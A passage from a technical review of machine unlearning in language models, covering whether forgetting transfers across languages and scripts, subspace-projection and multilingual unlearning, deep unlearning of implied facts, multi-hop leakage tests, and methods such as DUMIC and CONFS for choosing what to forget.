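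In several of the paper's own examples, forgetting does appear to spread to other languages. In one set of runs, unlearning in English reduced the probability of Russian answers to 38% of its earlier value, and unlearning in Russian reduced that of English answers to 20%. Unlearning in Farsi reduced the probability of Arabic answers to 31%, but unlearning in Arabic barely affected Farsi answers.

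The probability of the correct answer also falls when a model breaks down. After unlearning in French with GradDiff, the model answered a French question about Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's awards by repeating fragments of his name. Its English answer was garbled too, and still mentioned his contributions to French literature, which the model was supposed to forget. After unlearning in English, the model invented an award in English but gave the correct one, the Prix Goncourt, in French. The French question also translated his surname as "Al-Koweïtien", so the model had to recognize a different name.

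Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning*, found that unlearned multilingual models often mix languages in their replies, which causes false negatives in tests that compare a reply's wording with a reference answer. A model that gives the right fact partly in another language can look as if it has forgotten it. Xiang and colleagues avoided some of these errors by scoring meaning. Their scorer agreed with human readers in 89% of cases, while ROUGE-L agreed in only 62% to 68% in the three languages they checked.

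### Subspace projection

Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, compared seven methods on 20 TOFU authors in English, Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese. They also wrote the Hindi and Chinese questions in Latin letters, for a total of seven language variants. Their preferred method, UNLEARN, uses subspace projection. It looks for the directions in the model's weights that support the target task and subtracts them, without training the model against any particular answer.

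The first step is to find those directions. UNLEARN trains one layer at a time on the target data, with all the other layers frozen. For layer $l$ it learns a matrix

$$T^l = FG,$$

where $F$ has only $k$ columns and $G$ only $k$ rows. With a small $k$, the matrix can hold only a few independent directions, so it has to keep the ones that matter most for the task.

Subtracting $T$ outright would also damage related tasks that use some of the same directions. The second step therefore finds a matrix $T_o$ for a related task in the same way and removes the overlap. Let $t_k$ be the singular vectors of $T$, which are its main directions, and $o_j$ those of $T_o$. Each $t_k$ becomes

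$$t_k' = t_k - \sum_j \frac{t_k\cdot o_j}{o_j\cdot o_j}\,o_j.$$

This is the Gram–Schmidt procedure from linear algebra. If the target direction is $(1,1)$ and the related task uses $(1,0)$, the overlap is $(1,0)$ and the part unique to the target is $(0,1)$.

In the last step, UNLEARN rebuilds a matrix $T'$ from the new vectors and changes the weights to

$$W' = W - \alpha T' - (1-\alpha)T.$$

With $\alpha=1$, it subtracts only the unique part. A smaller $\alpha$ also removes some of the shared part, which makes the model forget more but risks more damage. In the example, with $\alpha = 0.5$ it would subtract $(0.5, 1)$.

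The table shows forget quality, the p-value of TOFU's test, for Llama 3 after unlearning in English. Lizzo and Heck count a value above 0.1 as success. The FLAT method trains the model by maximizing a statistical divergence.

| Method | English questions | Spanish questions |
|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | below $10^{-24}$ | below $10^{-21}$ |
| NPO | 0.029 | below $10^{-13}$ |
| FLAT | 0.084 | below $10^{-11}$ |
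| UNLEARN | 0.257 | 0.197 |

Most of the standard methods failed in Spanish, but they had already failed in English, so they had no forgetting to transfer. NPO and FLAT are more informative because they came close to the threshold in English but missed it by many orders of magnitude in Spanish. UNLEARN passed in English, Spanish and Italian (0.249) but failed in Hindi (0.040), where the model's score for retained abilities fell from 0.410 to 0.284.

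A p-value above 0.1 means only that the test found no clear difference from the reference model. It doesn't measure how many facts the model retained, and someone asking in Spanish may still get some of them.

Lizzo and Heck report that forgetting transfers better in newer models, but their evidence has problems. After unlearning in English, forget quality on Hindi questions rose from 0.040 in Llama 3 to 0.085 in Llama 4, but on romanized Hindi it fell from 0.174 to 0.095. Mistral's Magistral model scores exactly 0.010 higher than its predecessor, Mixtral, on all nine pairings of English, Spanish and Italian. Separate experiments are very unlikely to produce the same difference every time, so those figures probably contain an error.

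### Language resources, linguistic closeness and script

Lu and Koehn explain transfer mainly by how much training text a language has. When asked a question in a high-resource language, their models tended to answer in that language or in English, apparently using knowledge that had spread between languages. When asked in a low-resource language, they more often answered in the language of the false articles. That would explain why unlearning in English worked for high-resource languages and unlearning in the language of the false articles worked for low-resource ones.

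Farashah and colleagues dispute this account because their results didn't track how well resourced the languages were. Differences in syntax predicted transfer best, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.40 depending on the method, followed by differences in the languages' sets of speech sounds, at 0.22 to 0.30. Even syntax explains only 12% to 16% of the variation. The 90 language pairs also come from only ten languages, so they aren't independent and the reported p-values are too low. Distance also can't explain why transfer between two languages, such as English and Russian, differs by direction, because the distance is the same both ways.

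In a rough comparison based on the five-language results on Qwen, unlearning in English lowered scores in the other languages by an average of 30 points, compared with 24 for German, 20 for Turkish, 14 for Chinese and 11 for Russian. Xiang and colleagues class English and Chinese as the two languages with high coverage in pretraining and suggest that forgetting transfers more strongly from such languages. The English result fits this suggestion, but unlearning in Chinese affected the other languages less than unlearning in Turkish did.

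Script fits these numbers better. English, German and Turkish use the Latin alphabet, and transfer of forgetting between them averaged 37 points, compared with 12 for all other pairs. Russian is in the same family as English and German but uses a different script, and transfer between Russian and those two averaged about 17 points. Turkish shares their script but belongs to another family, and transfer between Turkish and those two averaged about 35. In the Gemma run, these two averages were 18 and 36.

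Lizzo and Heck's romanized questions provide a more direct test because they change the script but not the language. In Aya 23, another multilingual model, unlearning in English with UNLEARN gave a forget quality of 0.040 on Hindi in its own script and 0.149 on romanized Hindi, and the figures for Chinese were 0.046 and 0.153. Unlearning in Hindi script failed on English questions, with a forget quality of 0.008, while unlearning in romanized Hindi passed, with 0.134. Llama 3 showed the same contrast. In Llama 4, the script of the Hindi questions made little difference after unlearning in English.

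The spelling of names may account for part of this. An invented author such as Nikolai Abilov can keep the same spelling in English, German and Turkish, but not in the Cyrillic alphabet or in Chinese characters. Unlearning that reacts mostly to a written name, as RMU did with "Challenger", would carry over only to languages that share the script. Script would also explain a result from Lu and Koehn, who tried unlearning in a close relative of the source language. Dutch articles removed 27 false replies from the model taught in German, but Hindi articles removed only 3 from the model taught in Urdu. Hindi and Urdu are very similar when spoken but use different scripts.

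Resources and closeness therefore both seem to matter, but neither reliably predicts transfer between a given pair of languages. It is also unclear which direction of transfer is stronger. Unlearning in English affected Russian more than the reverse in both Qwen and Gemma, while Farashah and colleagues give an example of the opposite in Aya. The studies used different models, losses and scores, and any of these could explain the conflicting results.

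In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (October 2026), Lizzo and Heck treat each language as a separate access path to the same information and argue that successful unlearning in one language can't support a claim about privacy. They again find that transfer is uneven and asymmetric, but this isn't independent confirmation because the results come from the same experiments as their January paper. For the new paper, bilingual reviewers also checked the translations of 400 examples in each variant and passed between 93% and 99% of them, so translation errors are unlikely to have caused the large gaps.

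### Unlearning in several languages at once

A developer could put several languages in the forget set so that forgetting might spread to the others. In the Qwen model taught in all five languages, this worked much better than using any single language. The table compares the points lost in languages outside the forget set.

| Forget-set languages | Left-out language | Lost after joint unlearning | Most lost after unlearning in any one of them |
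|---|---|---|---|
| English, Chinese, Russian | German | 84 | 45 |
| English, Chinese, Russian | Turkish | 75 | 49 |
| English, German, Russian | Chinese | 68 | 8 |
| English, German, Russian | Turkish | 79 | 49 |
| English, German, Turkish | Chinese | 58 | 8 |
| English, German, Turkish | Russian | 63 | 21 |
| German, Chinese, Russian | English | 84 | 39 |
| German, Chinese, Russian | Turkish | 64 | 28 |

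Unlearning in English, German or Turkish alone lowered scores on Chinese answers by 8 points or less, while unlearning in all three together lowered them by 58. Scores on retained authors fell by at most 2 points, so the model hadn't simply stopped answering. But the joint forget sets contained three times as many question-answer pairs, and Xiang and colleagues didn't train on one language for three times as long as a comparison. Some of the larger drop may therefore come from more training rather than more languages.

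Lizzo and Heck trained on every variant except one and report that this helped each left-out variant. In Llama 4, forget quality on Spanish was 0.423, compared with 0.218 after training on the best single language. In their detailed results, however, joint unlearning in Aya 23 gave 0.165 on Spanish, below the 0.248 from English alone. When Hindi was left out, the forget set still included romanized Hindi, so the language itself wasn't new.

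Lu and Koehn found the reverse, with more false replies after unlearning in 20 other languages. Differences in their setup could explain this. The 20 languages included neither English nor the language the false news came from, and Llama 3 probably processes some of them, such as Kamba and Dyula, poorly. They also only doubled the amount of data, so each language had about a tenth of the articles used in a single-language run. In the Qwen experiment, the model had learned the facts in every language in the forget set. Joint unlearning may depend on using languages in which the model has learned the fact well, though nobody has tested that separately.

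To identify the language a model learned something from, Lu and Koehn suggest comparing how well the model predicts the text in different languages. After training on German false news, their model predicted the German articles far better than the versions in other languages. They also report that unlearning with a mixture of several languages works as long as the mixture includes English and the source language.

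### One store of facts or several

Weak transfer could mean that a model stores a separate copy of a fact for each language, or that it stores one copy and has lost only the ability to state it in the language of the forget set. Low scores are consistent with both explanations.

Lizzo and Heck tried to determine whether a model stores a separate copy of a fact for each language or a single copy that all languages use. They found the directions in the weights for the TOFU authors in each language, separated what the languages had in common from what was specific to each, and removed one part at a time. Removing the common part caused forgetting in all languages and left general ability largely intact, which should not have happened if each language had its own complete copy. Removing the part specific to one language caused forgetting in that language and little elsewhere, which should not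 have happened if all languages could use a single copy equally well. The results suggest that the model needs both a shared part and a smaller language-specific part to give an answer.

To find where in the network unlearning acts, Xiang and colleagues recorded the hidden state at the end of each question in every layer. They compared these states before and after unlearning using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. When the model unlearned facts in the language it had learned them in, the states stayed very similar through about the first two thirds of the layers and then diverged sharply, with Chinese changing somewhat earlier. Unlearning also barely changed the similarity between an English question and its translation until the late layers. This suggests that the model still represents the question in much the same way in every language, and that unlearning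 mainly changes how it turns that representation into words. About half of the lost knowledge could be recovered in Qwen, and 90% in Gemma.

Cosine similarity in the same paper is high even between unrelated questions, so a high value doesn't show that the model is retrieving the same fact. In a two-dimensional plot of the hidden states, the states for Chinese questions before and after unlearning had separated by layer 10. The average shift between the original and unlearned models was also roughly constant across layers for most languages. Unlearning therefore alters the earlier layers too, although it mostly preserves the relation between languages there. The analysis also concerns models trained to refuse, and changes in the late layers may be enough to produce a refusal.

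Unlearning in English can lower the Turkish score by 55 points in a model that had learned the facts only in Turkish and scored 11 on English questions. Even if unlearning mainly changes the late layers, internal representations shared between languages would explain this. Training could make the late layers produce a refusal whenever the middle layers represent a particular author, and a Turkish question about that author would produce a similar representation to an English one. Xiang and colleagues found some support for this explanation. Transfer between two languages was moderately correlated (0.50) with how much a model's score improved when it could answer in the language in which it had learned the facts.

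On this account, what triggers the refusal depends partly on the language or script, so the model may refuse a question in English but still retrieve the shared fact when asked in Chinese. Weak transfer to Chinese is therefore not evidence that the model stores a separate Chinese copy of the fact.

### Facts known in many languages

Nearly all of this evidence comes from facts that researchers added by fine-tuning, often as close translations of the same sentences. Models learn about real events, such as the Challenger disaster, from separate accounts in English, French, Russian and other languages, which vary in number and detail and are not sentence-by-sentence translations. SUITE's French and Spanish questions exposed few additional facts about such events, but both languages are close to English and use the Latin alphabet.

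Farashah and colleagues report one result on knowledge from pretraining. When they trained Aya in English to stop choosing national stereotypes in multiple-choice questions, it chose fewer of them in all ten languages. This transfer was much broader than they found for invented authors. However, the training rewarded the answer "Unknown", which was available in every question. Aya could have learned a general tendency to pick that option, which carried over to other languages without the model losing any association between a nationality and a trait.

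A test on real facts could use ones that the original model answers correctly in every language under study, which would avoid floor effects without teaching the model anything first. Some facts should be well documented in many languages and others mainly in one, such as the career of a regional politician. If Lu and Koehn's account holds for pretraining, unlearning in English should work well for facts learned mainly from English texts and less well for those learned mainly from Russian or Hindi texts.

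An experiment could also vary whether the answer is written the same way in each language. "73" is the same in English, French and Russian, while the name of a failed part has to be translated. If the model forgot the numerical answers in Russian but not the translated ones, the unlearning would probably have suppressed the answer's tokens rather than the fact. Asking each question twice, once for a reply in Russian and once for a reply in English, would show whether the model had lost the fact or only one way of stating it. Running the same tests on retained facts in each language would show whether the model had just become worse at Russian.

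## Whether forgetting reaches implied facts and unlisted facts about the same subject

A model that has unlearned that Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff can still derive the number if it retains the times of both events. One question is therefore whether unlearning a fact also removes the facts that imply it. Another is whether it affects other facts about the same subject. Someone may list for removal only five of the ten facts a model has learned about a subject, and unlearning those five may or may not affect the rest.

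### Superficial and deep unlearning

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, call unlearning superficial if the model loses the target fact but keeps other facts from which it follows. Let $K$ be the facts the model knows and $R$ a set of logical rules. The deductive closure $\Omega(K,R)$ contains everything in $K$ and everything that repeated use of the rules can add. A method that removes the facts $U$ deeply unlearns the target $k$ if

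$$k \notin \Omega(K\setminus U,\,R).$$

Deleting everything would block every deduction of the target, so Wu and colleagues also define a minimal deep unlearning set, which is a set of facts whose removal does this and which has no smaller subset that would be enough.

Suppose a model knows four facts about an invented family: Ada's child is Ben, Ben's mother is Ada, Cara's mother is Ada, and Ben's sister is Cara. The unlearning target is the fact that Ada's child is Ben. Someone could deduce it from the fact that Ben's mother is Ada, or from the two facts about Cara (ignoring half-sisters). If the model forgets only the target and the fact that Ben's mother is Ada, the target can still be deduced from the facts about Cara. To prevent this, the model must also forget one of those two facts, so there are two minimal sets of facts to forget, each containing three.

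Two measures describe how close a method comes. Recall is the share of a minimal set that the method removed, using whichever minimal set gives the highest share:

$$\text{Recall} = \max_{U^*}\frac{|U\cap U^*|}{|U^*|}.$$

Accuracy is the share of facts outside that set that the model still knows.

| Facts removed | Can someone deduce the target? | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada's child | Yes, from Ben's mother or through Cara | 1/3 | 1 |
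| Ada's child, Ben's mother | Yes, through Cara | 2/3 | 1 |
| Ada's child, Ben's mother, Cara's mother | No | 1 | 1 |
| All four | No | 1 | 0 |

Recall is 1 only when the target can no longer be deduced, so even a recall of 0.8 means that someone can still work it out.

### Removing one fact from a family

Wu and colleagues taught four models 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, with 48 rules connecting the relationships. They then tried to remove 55 of the relationships, one at a time, using gradient ascent, NPO, task vectors and a version of Eldan and Russinovich's method. Finding the best minimal set exactly can take too much computation, so they generated several minimal sets at random for each target and used the closest match.

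Gradient ascent could remove the target fact alone with little loss of other facts, but removing enough of its supporting facts caused much greater loss. The table shows accuracy once recall had reached at least 0.8.

| Model | Gradient ascent | NPO | Task vector | Eldan and Russinovich's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
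| Llama2-7B | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

Even at the best accuracy, 0.77, removing one fact causes the model to lose about 160 of the 700 facts, and this result still allows recall below 1. Some of the difficulty comes from the task itself, since a minimal set can contain more than ten facts. But accuracy doesn't count the loss of facts in the minimal set, so all of the damage in the table is to facts outside that set.

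Much of this damage was to the family relationships. With gradient ascent on the two Llama models, accuracy was above 0.8 on biographical facts but only about 0.6 on relationships. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the relationships being closer to the targets. The form of the questions may also matter, because the model answers all 400 relationship questions with one of eleven words, such as "father" or "child". Training that makes "child" less likely for one pair of people could easily do the same for others. Some supporting facts may therefore have disappeared because they shared an answer with the target, which would raise recall even if forgetting had not spread along the deductions.

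The results also depend on the deduction rules. One rule that Wu and colleagues print would make a woman's husband the child of her parents, which is presumably a misprint. The experiment measures what an outsider could deduce from the surviving facts, not whether the model makes the deduction itself.

### Likely inferences

Few facts follow from others as strictly as these, so Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, measured how strongly the surrounding facts suggest the target fact. They took 200 facts that each of two models already knew from YAGO3-10, a database built largely from Wikipedia. After unlearning, they asked the model about nearby facts to find chains of up to three that connected the target fact's subject and object.

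The model had to answer each question with "Yes", "No" or "Unknown". Wei and colleagues measured its uncertainty by the entropy of the three probabilities,

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i,$$

after adjusting the probabilities to match how often the model was right. They kept a fact if the model answered "Yes" with an entropy of at most 1, which is the value when "Yes" and one other answer have equal probability. Another language model, o4-mini, then read the surviving facts and rated from 0 to 5 how confidently it could infer the target from them alone.

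In one example, the target fact was that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. Unlearning raised the entropy for this fact from 0.25 to 1.13, so it no longer counted as known. But the model retained the facts that the firm was known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owned Brookfield Place. The judge inferred the target from those two facts. The inference is a reasonable guess but not a deduction, since the firm could have designed a different building for the same owner.

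The table gives the average relative fall in the judge's rating, where 1 would mean the judge could no longer infer any target. The first score uses only the target and the model's confidence in it, and the second adds the surrounding facts. The last column shows how often the model's answers to questions about other nearby facts stayed the same. In the first three rows, Wei and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters. NegGrad+ works like GradDiff.

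| Model, method and form of the forget set | Target alone | With surrounding facts | Other nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SCRUB, sentences | 0.21 | 0.03 | 99.7% |
| Llama, NPO, questions | 0.69 | 0.59 | 93.6% |
| Qwen, NPO, sentences | 0.39 | 0.24 | 94.3% |
| Qwen, NegGrad+, sentences | 0.70 | 0.53 | 84.8% |
| Llama, SCRUB, questions | 0.96 | 0.66 | 14.5% |

Testing only the target fact overstated forgetting in every setting. Wei and colleagues report that the forgetting score usually fell by at least 20% when they included the surrounding facts, and by more than 30% in over half of cases. Many of the larger percentage drops are small in absolute terms because there was almost no forgetting to begin with. In one run, the score fell by 74%, from 0.027 to 0.007.

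The last row is harder to interpret because the training questions had the same "Yes", "No" or "Unknown" format as the test. The model in that row changed most of its answers about other nearby facts, so it may have become less likely to answer "Yes" in general. The test would then exclude the surrounding facts even if the model still knew them.

When Wei and colleagues lowered the entropy limit to require more confidence, fewer surrounding facts qualified and unlearning also looked more successful. They conclude that even low-confidence facts can reveal the target. The judge's ratings correlated strongly with those of three doctoral students on 50 targets, so they probably reflect what a person would infer. But a plausible inference can be wrong. Wei and colleagues could have checked for this by giving the judge the same surrounding facts with a false target, such as another architect who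 had worked for the same owner. If the judge rated many false targets as highly as true ones, the surrounding facts would reveal less than the scores suggest.

### Removing a few supporting facts

In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) try to find and remove the supporting facts from which a model could infer the target fact. Their method, DUMIC, asks the model about the target fact's subject, then about the people and things named in its answers, and repeats this until it reaches the other entity in the target fact. It also reads possible names from the model's intermediate layers, in case the model associates them with the subject without mentioning them. A language model then discards chains of facts that don't support the target.

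To choose what to remove, DUMIC gives each supporting fact $t$ a cost $c(t)$ equal to the model's confidence in it. It then finds the cheapest set $C$ that breaks every chain:

$$C^*=\arg\min_C \sum_{t\in C}c(t).$$

In the family example, suppose the model is 90% confident about Cara's mother and 60% confident that Cara is Ben's sister. DUMIC would break the chain through Cara by removing the sister relationship. It weighs facts only by the model's confidence in them, so it may remove an uncertain but important fact.

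Wang and colleagues tested this on 100 facts about Harry Potter characters, choosing those with the most supporting chains. They compared unlearning the targets alone, the targets plus every supporting fact found, and the targets plus the facts DUMIC selected. The table shows the results for NPO with a retain term. The chain score is 1 if every chain contains a fact the model no longer states correctly, with partial credit if the model has only become less confident.

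| Model | Facts in the forget set | Chain score | Other nearby answers unchanged | Reasoning test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets only | 0.56 | 95% | 88% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | All supporting facts | 0.95 | 61% | 88% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | DUMIC's selection | 0.88 | 89% | 89% |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets only | 0.39 | 93% | 78% |
| Gemma4-31B | All supporting facts | 1.00 | 20% | 66% |
| Gemma4-31B | DUMIC's selection | 0.58 | 84% | 74% |

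Unlearning the facts DUMIC selected weakened more chains than unlearning the targets alone, and did much less damage than unlearning every supporting fact. The difference in damage was even larger for gradient ascent on Gemma, where unlearning every supporting fact reduced both nearby answers and reasoning to zero, while DUMIC kept them at 91% and 70%.

A model with a high chain score may still reveal a target, because the score is an average and one unbroken chain is enough to deduce a target. The score also leaves out the target itself, so a model could score well and still answer the direct question.

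DUMIC can only break chains it finds. It found 2,618 valid chains in Qwen and 1,376 in Gemma, compared with 3,197 and 2,794 when Wang and colleagues searched a graph built from the books. It found at least one chain for 93% of Gemma's targets, but often missed others for the same target. The method also became less effective with more targets. On Qwen, the average chain score across five losses fell from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.92 for 100 and 0.73 for 200. Wang and colleagues suggest that the search may have found fewer of the chains for the added targets.

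### Questions that use the removed fact as a step

Other studies test for implied knowledge with multi-hop questions, which require the model to combine two or more facts. "Who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance?" is a two-hop question because the model has to identify *The Shining* and then its author. If the target is that Stephen King wrote *The Shining*, a model that answers correctly has probably used the target itself or learned to link Torrance directly with King, so its answer doesn't show that it deduced the target from other facts. SUITE's indirect questions test for surviving facts in much the same way.

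Shah, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unlearning Mirage*, generate such questions by asking the model about King before unlearning. They turn its replies into a network of linked facts, follow the links outwards, and combine up to three facts in one question. On people from RWKU, the average results for 12 unlearning methods on Llama 3.1 8B were as follows.

| | One hop | Two hops | Three hops |
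|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before unlearning | 98.6% | 97.2% | 84.1% |
| Average accuracy after unlearning | 20.1% | 27.0% | 33.9% |
| Share of the original accuracy left | 20% | 28% | 40% |

After unlearning, accuracy rose with the number of hops for all 12 methods, although three-hop questions had been the hardest before. Averages were similar for Phi-4-mini, Granite and TOFU's fictional authors. Replacing the name of an intermediate person or thing with an alias raised accuracy on two-hop questions by another 2.4 points. The original model's accuracy changed by only 0.2 points, so the aliases hadn't simply made the questions easier. Showing the model how to work through the questions step by step made almost no difference.

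Shah and colleagues looked for an explanation by translating hidden activations from the model's layers into words. For direct questions, the answer usually appeared in the middle layers. For two-hop questions, the intermediate answer appeared in the early layers and the final answer appeared later. They suggest that unlearning mainly disrupts the processing used for direct questions. This is plausible, but the analysis only shows where the original model finds its answers, so it doesn't establish that unlearning left the later processing for two-hop questions intact.

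In *GONE*, Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) also built a benchmark from linked facts, taken from Wikidata and a database of common-sense knowledge. They trained only on direct questions and tested on paraphrases, reversed questions and multi-hop questions. Before unlearning, Mistral could answer far fewer of the multi-hop questions than Llama, so the table shows the score after unlearning divided by the score before it, using the Wikidata facts.

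| Model and method | Direct | Paraphrase | Reversed | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, NPO | 39% | 45% | 88% | 67% |
| Llama 3 8B, NEDS | 0% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B, gradient ascent | 2% | 4% | 107% | 53% |
| Mistral 7B, NPO | 1% | 1% | 42% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B, NEDS | 0% | 0% | 69% | 0% |

Dahal and colleagues propose NEDS, which combines the NPO loss with ordinary training on ten facts close to the target. It did best overall, but reversed questions still brought out many facts. NPO alone left most multi-hop answers in Llama but almost none in Mistral, so multi-hop leakage isn't inevitable after the direct answer is removed. The scores come from ROUGE, which gives nonsense a zero, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the model forgot the fact. The scores may also reflect changes in style, since NPO raised Llama's score on retained facts from 0.73 to 0.94.

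Most multi-hop questions in these studies follow a chain of facts. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares six kinds of reasoning across six unlearning methods and three models. Besides chains, its questions require the model to apply a general rule, recognize an alias, find what several conditions have in common, eliminate alternatives, or reason backwards from something false. The table shows how much of their original accuracy the models lost through unlearning.

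| Type of question | NPO, Llama 3.1 8B | RMU, Llama 3.1 8B | NPO, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 72% | 22% | 59% |
| Chain of facts | 61% | 33% | 66% |
| General rule | 63% | 7% | 55% |
| Alias | 60% | 82% | 50% |
| Shared conditions | 44% | 88% | 66% |
| Elimination | 31% | 81% | 16% |
| Reasoning backwards | 27% | 11% | 42% |

These results don't show the steady increase that Shah and colleagues found. Chain questions leaked more than direct ones in ten of the 18 combinations of model and method, and less in the other eight. Elimination questions resisted gradient ascent, NPO and task vectors on all three models, but on Llama, RMU suppressed them far more than it suppressed direct questions.

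Guessing probably explains some of the variation. In one example, the forgotten fact is that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, and the question asks on which continent he held citizenship. A model could guess Europe from his name, and that answer wouldn't reveal that he was a French citizen. Elimination questions also narrow the choice. One method also raised Llama's accuracy on rule questions by 55%, which surviving knowledge can't explain. Such a rise is possible only if the original model answered fewer than 65% correctly, but Qian and colleagues describe their models as more than 80% accurate.

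A model may also fail multi-hop questions because unlearning damaged its reasoning, rather than because it forgot the facts. On one dataset, the method that removed the most knowledge from Llama also halved its score on a general reasoning test. RMU left reasoning almost unchanged but removed little knowledge. Qian and colleagues tried to recover forgotten answers without teaching the models anything new, and often had more success with multi-hop questions than with direct ones. This suggests some of the missing answers were still in the models.

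### Facts that the request leaves out

Kim and colleagues tested whether removing some facts about a person also removes the others. They taught a model ten question-answer pairs about each of 20 TOFU authors, then applied gradient ascent to five of the ten. The table shows the average probability of the correct answers.

| Training steps | Requested facts | Omitted facts about the same authors | Facts about other authors |
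|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| 24 | 0.650 | 0.901 | 0.888 |
| 36 | 0.442 | 0.740 | 0.749 |
| 60 | 0.312 | 0.624 | 0.658 |

The probability of the omitted facts fell from 0.996 to 0.624, but the probability of facts about other authors fell nearly as far, so the drop is little evidence that forgetting had partly spread to the whole person. At step 60, the omitted facts had lost only about 3.5 percentage points more than the facts about other authors, while the requested facts had lost about 35 points more.

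To separate spread from general damage, Kim and colleagues define the entity generalization effect. It is the rise in loss on the omitted facts minus the rise in loss on facts about other people:

$$E_{\text{eg}}=\Delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{omitted}}-\Delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{other}}\approx \eta\big(\langle g_F,g_{\text{omitted}}\rangle-\langle g_F,g_{\text{other}}\rangle\big).$$

The approximation uses the first-order rule from earlier, with $g_F$ as the gradient on the requested facts. If unlearning targets the whole person, the estimated effect should be positive. It stayed near zero throughout training, while the same calculation for the requested facts gave a sharp increase.

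GONE offers some support from real facts, because its retain questions concern the same subject as the target. If the target is Einstein's Nobel Prize, the model should still give his birthplace correctly. Llama's score on these questions didn't fall after gradient ascent or NPO, but gradient ascent had removed few of the target facts. The Mistral results are more informative, since both methods removed nearly all of its direct answers about the targets without lowering its score on other facts about the same subjects.

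Forgetting sometimes spreads across a subject. JensUn's narrow training on the Challenger disaster also suppressed other facts about the shuttle's history, and models in the Eval-DU+ experiments lost facts together when they had learned them from the same paragraph. TOFU teaches each fact through a separate question, which may be why Kim and colleagues saw so little spread. Their detailed experiment also uses only gradient ascent, whereas training a model to refuse could lead it to refuse based on the person's name.

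### Asking the model what it knows

If forgetting doesn't spread to omitted facts, a person who wants everything about them removed needs a complete list. But they can't see what the model knows, so they may list facts it never learned. Kim and colleagues added five such facts per author to the forget set. After 60 unlearning steps, the probability of answers about other authors was 0.412 with the additions and 0.658 without them. For the requested facts that the model did know, the probability was only slightly lower with the additions, at 0.292 instead of 0.312. The extra updates had no stored facts to remove, so they mostly damaged other knowledge.

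The proposed remedy, CONFS, builds the forget set from the model's own answers about a person. It first prompts the model with only the person's name and uses GPT-4o to split the replies into single facts. It then prompts for further details, such as the publication year of a book the model has mentioned. Finally, it turns the facts into questions, samples several answers to each, and drops the facts for which the answers are inconsistent. It keeps a false claim if the model repeats it, since users could still see it.

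The table compares CONFS with TOFU's own questions and with text that the model wrote about each author, as in RWKU. It gives the average probability of the correct answers after unlearning 20 authors.

| Source of the forget set | Gradient ascent, target authors | Gradient ascent, other authors | NPO, target authors | NPO, other authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU's own questions | 0.303 | 0.331 | 0.318 | 0.353 |
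| Text written by the model | 0.385 | 0.368 | 0.634 | 0.580 |
| CONFS | 0.372 | 0.621 | 0.443 | 0.681 |

With CONFS, the model forgot slightly less than with TOFU's own questions but retained far more about other authors. Better knowledge of the target can't explain that advantage, because TOFU's questions match what the model had learned. The forget sets also differ in size and wording, which probably affected how much damage training did. CONFS is still clearly better than the model's own text, and that comparison matters more when the original data are unavailable.

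The method only partly solves the problem. By Kim and colleagues' measure, 54% of the CONFS forget set was still information the model had never learned, compared with 68% for the model's own text. The method could also miss facts that the model reveals only when asked a very specific question. It suits requests to remove everything about a person, but someone who wants only their address removed would need a narrower forget set.

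### How much should unlearning remove?

DUMIC adds some facts linked to the target to the forget set, while NEDS trains the model to keep linked facts. Which is better depends on whether unlearning should make the target impossible to infer or only remove the target itself.

The case for blocking inference is that a person who asks a company to delete a private fact wants nobody to be able to get it from the model. Shah and colleagues argue that users and regulators care about this however the question is asked. If someone can work out the fact from the model's answers to two harmless questions, blocking the direct question offers little protection.

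The supporting facts, which together imply the fact to be forgotten, are true, and nobody asked to remove them. To hide that Ada is Ben's mother, a developer may have to make the model forget who Cara's mother is, although Cara has made no request. The usual measures don't count this loss. Wu and colleagues' accuracy excludes facts in the minimal set, and Wang and colleagues' test of nearby facts excludes all the supporting facts they found. A method can therefore get a perfect retention score even after deleting a dozen true facts to hide one.

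Preventing a model from deducing a forgotten fact may also achieve little if the supporting facts are public. Anyone can look up when Challenger lifted off and when it broke apart, so removing those times from a model wouldn't hide that the flight lasted 73 seconds. The argument for deep unlearning is strongest when the model is the only practical source of the supporting facts.

The classical standard doesn't require blocking every deduction either. A model retrained without the sentence about Ada and Ben would still learn about Cara from other sentences, and might deduce the relationship from them. Shah and colleagues define removal by comparison with a model trained without the forget-set examples, but they don't measure how well such a model answers their multi-hop questions. Some answers they count as failures might therefore meet their definition of removal. On TOFU, that comparison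 would take only another fine-tuning run.

### Measuring how much deduction leaks

An experiment with invented families could distinguish facts that a model deduces from facts that unlearning failed to remove. One model would learn a target fact and its supporting facts, then unlearn the target. A second would learn only the supporting facts, and a third would learn neither. The third would show how often guessing gives the right answer, and the second would show how much deduction adds.

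Suppose the three models answer the target question correctly 30%, 25% and 10% of the time. Deduction would then account for about 15 points, the gap between the second and third models, and incomplete removal for about five, the gap between the first and second. The models would also need to be tested on the supporting facts, because unlearning may have damaged the first model's knowledge of them and made deduction harder for it than for the second.

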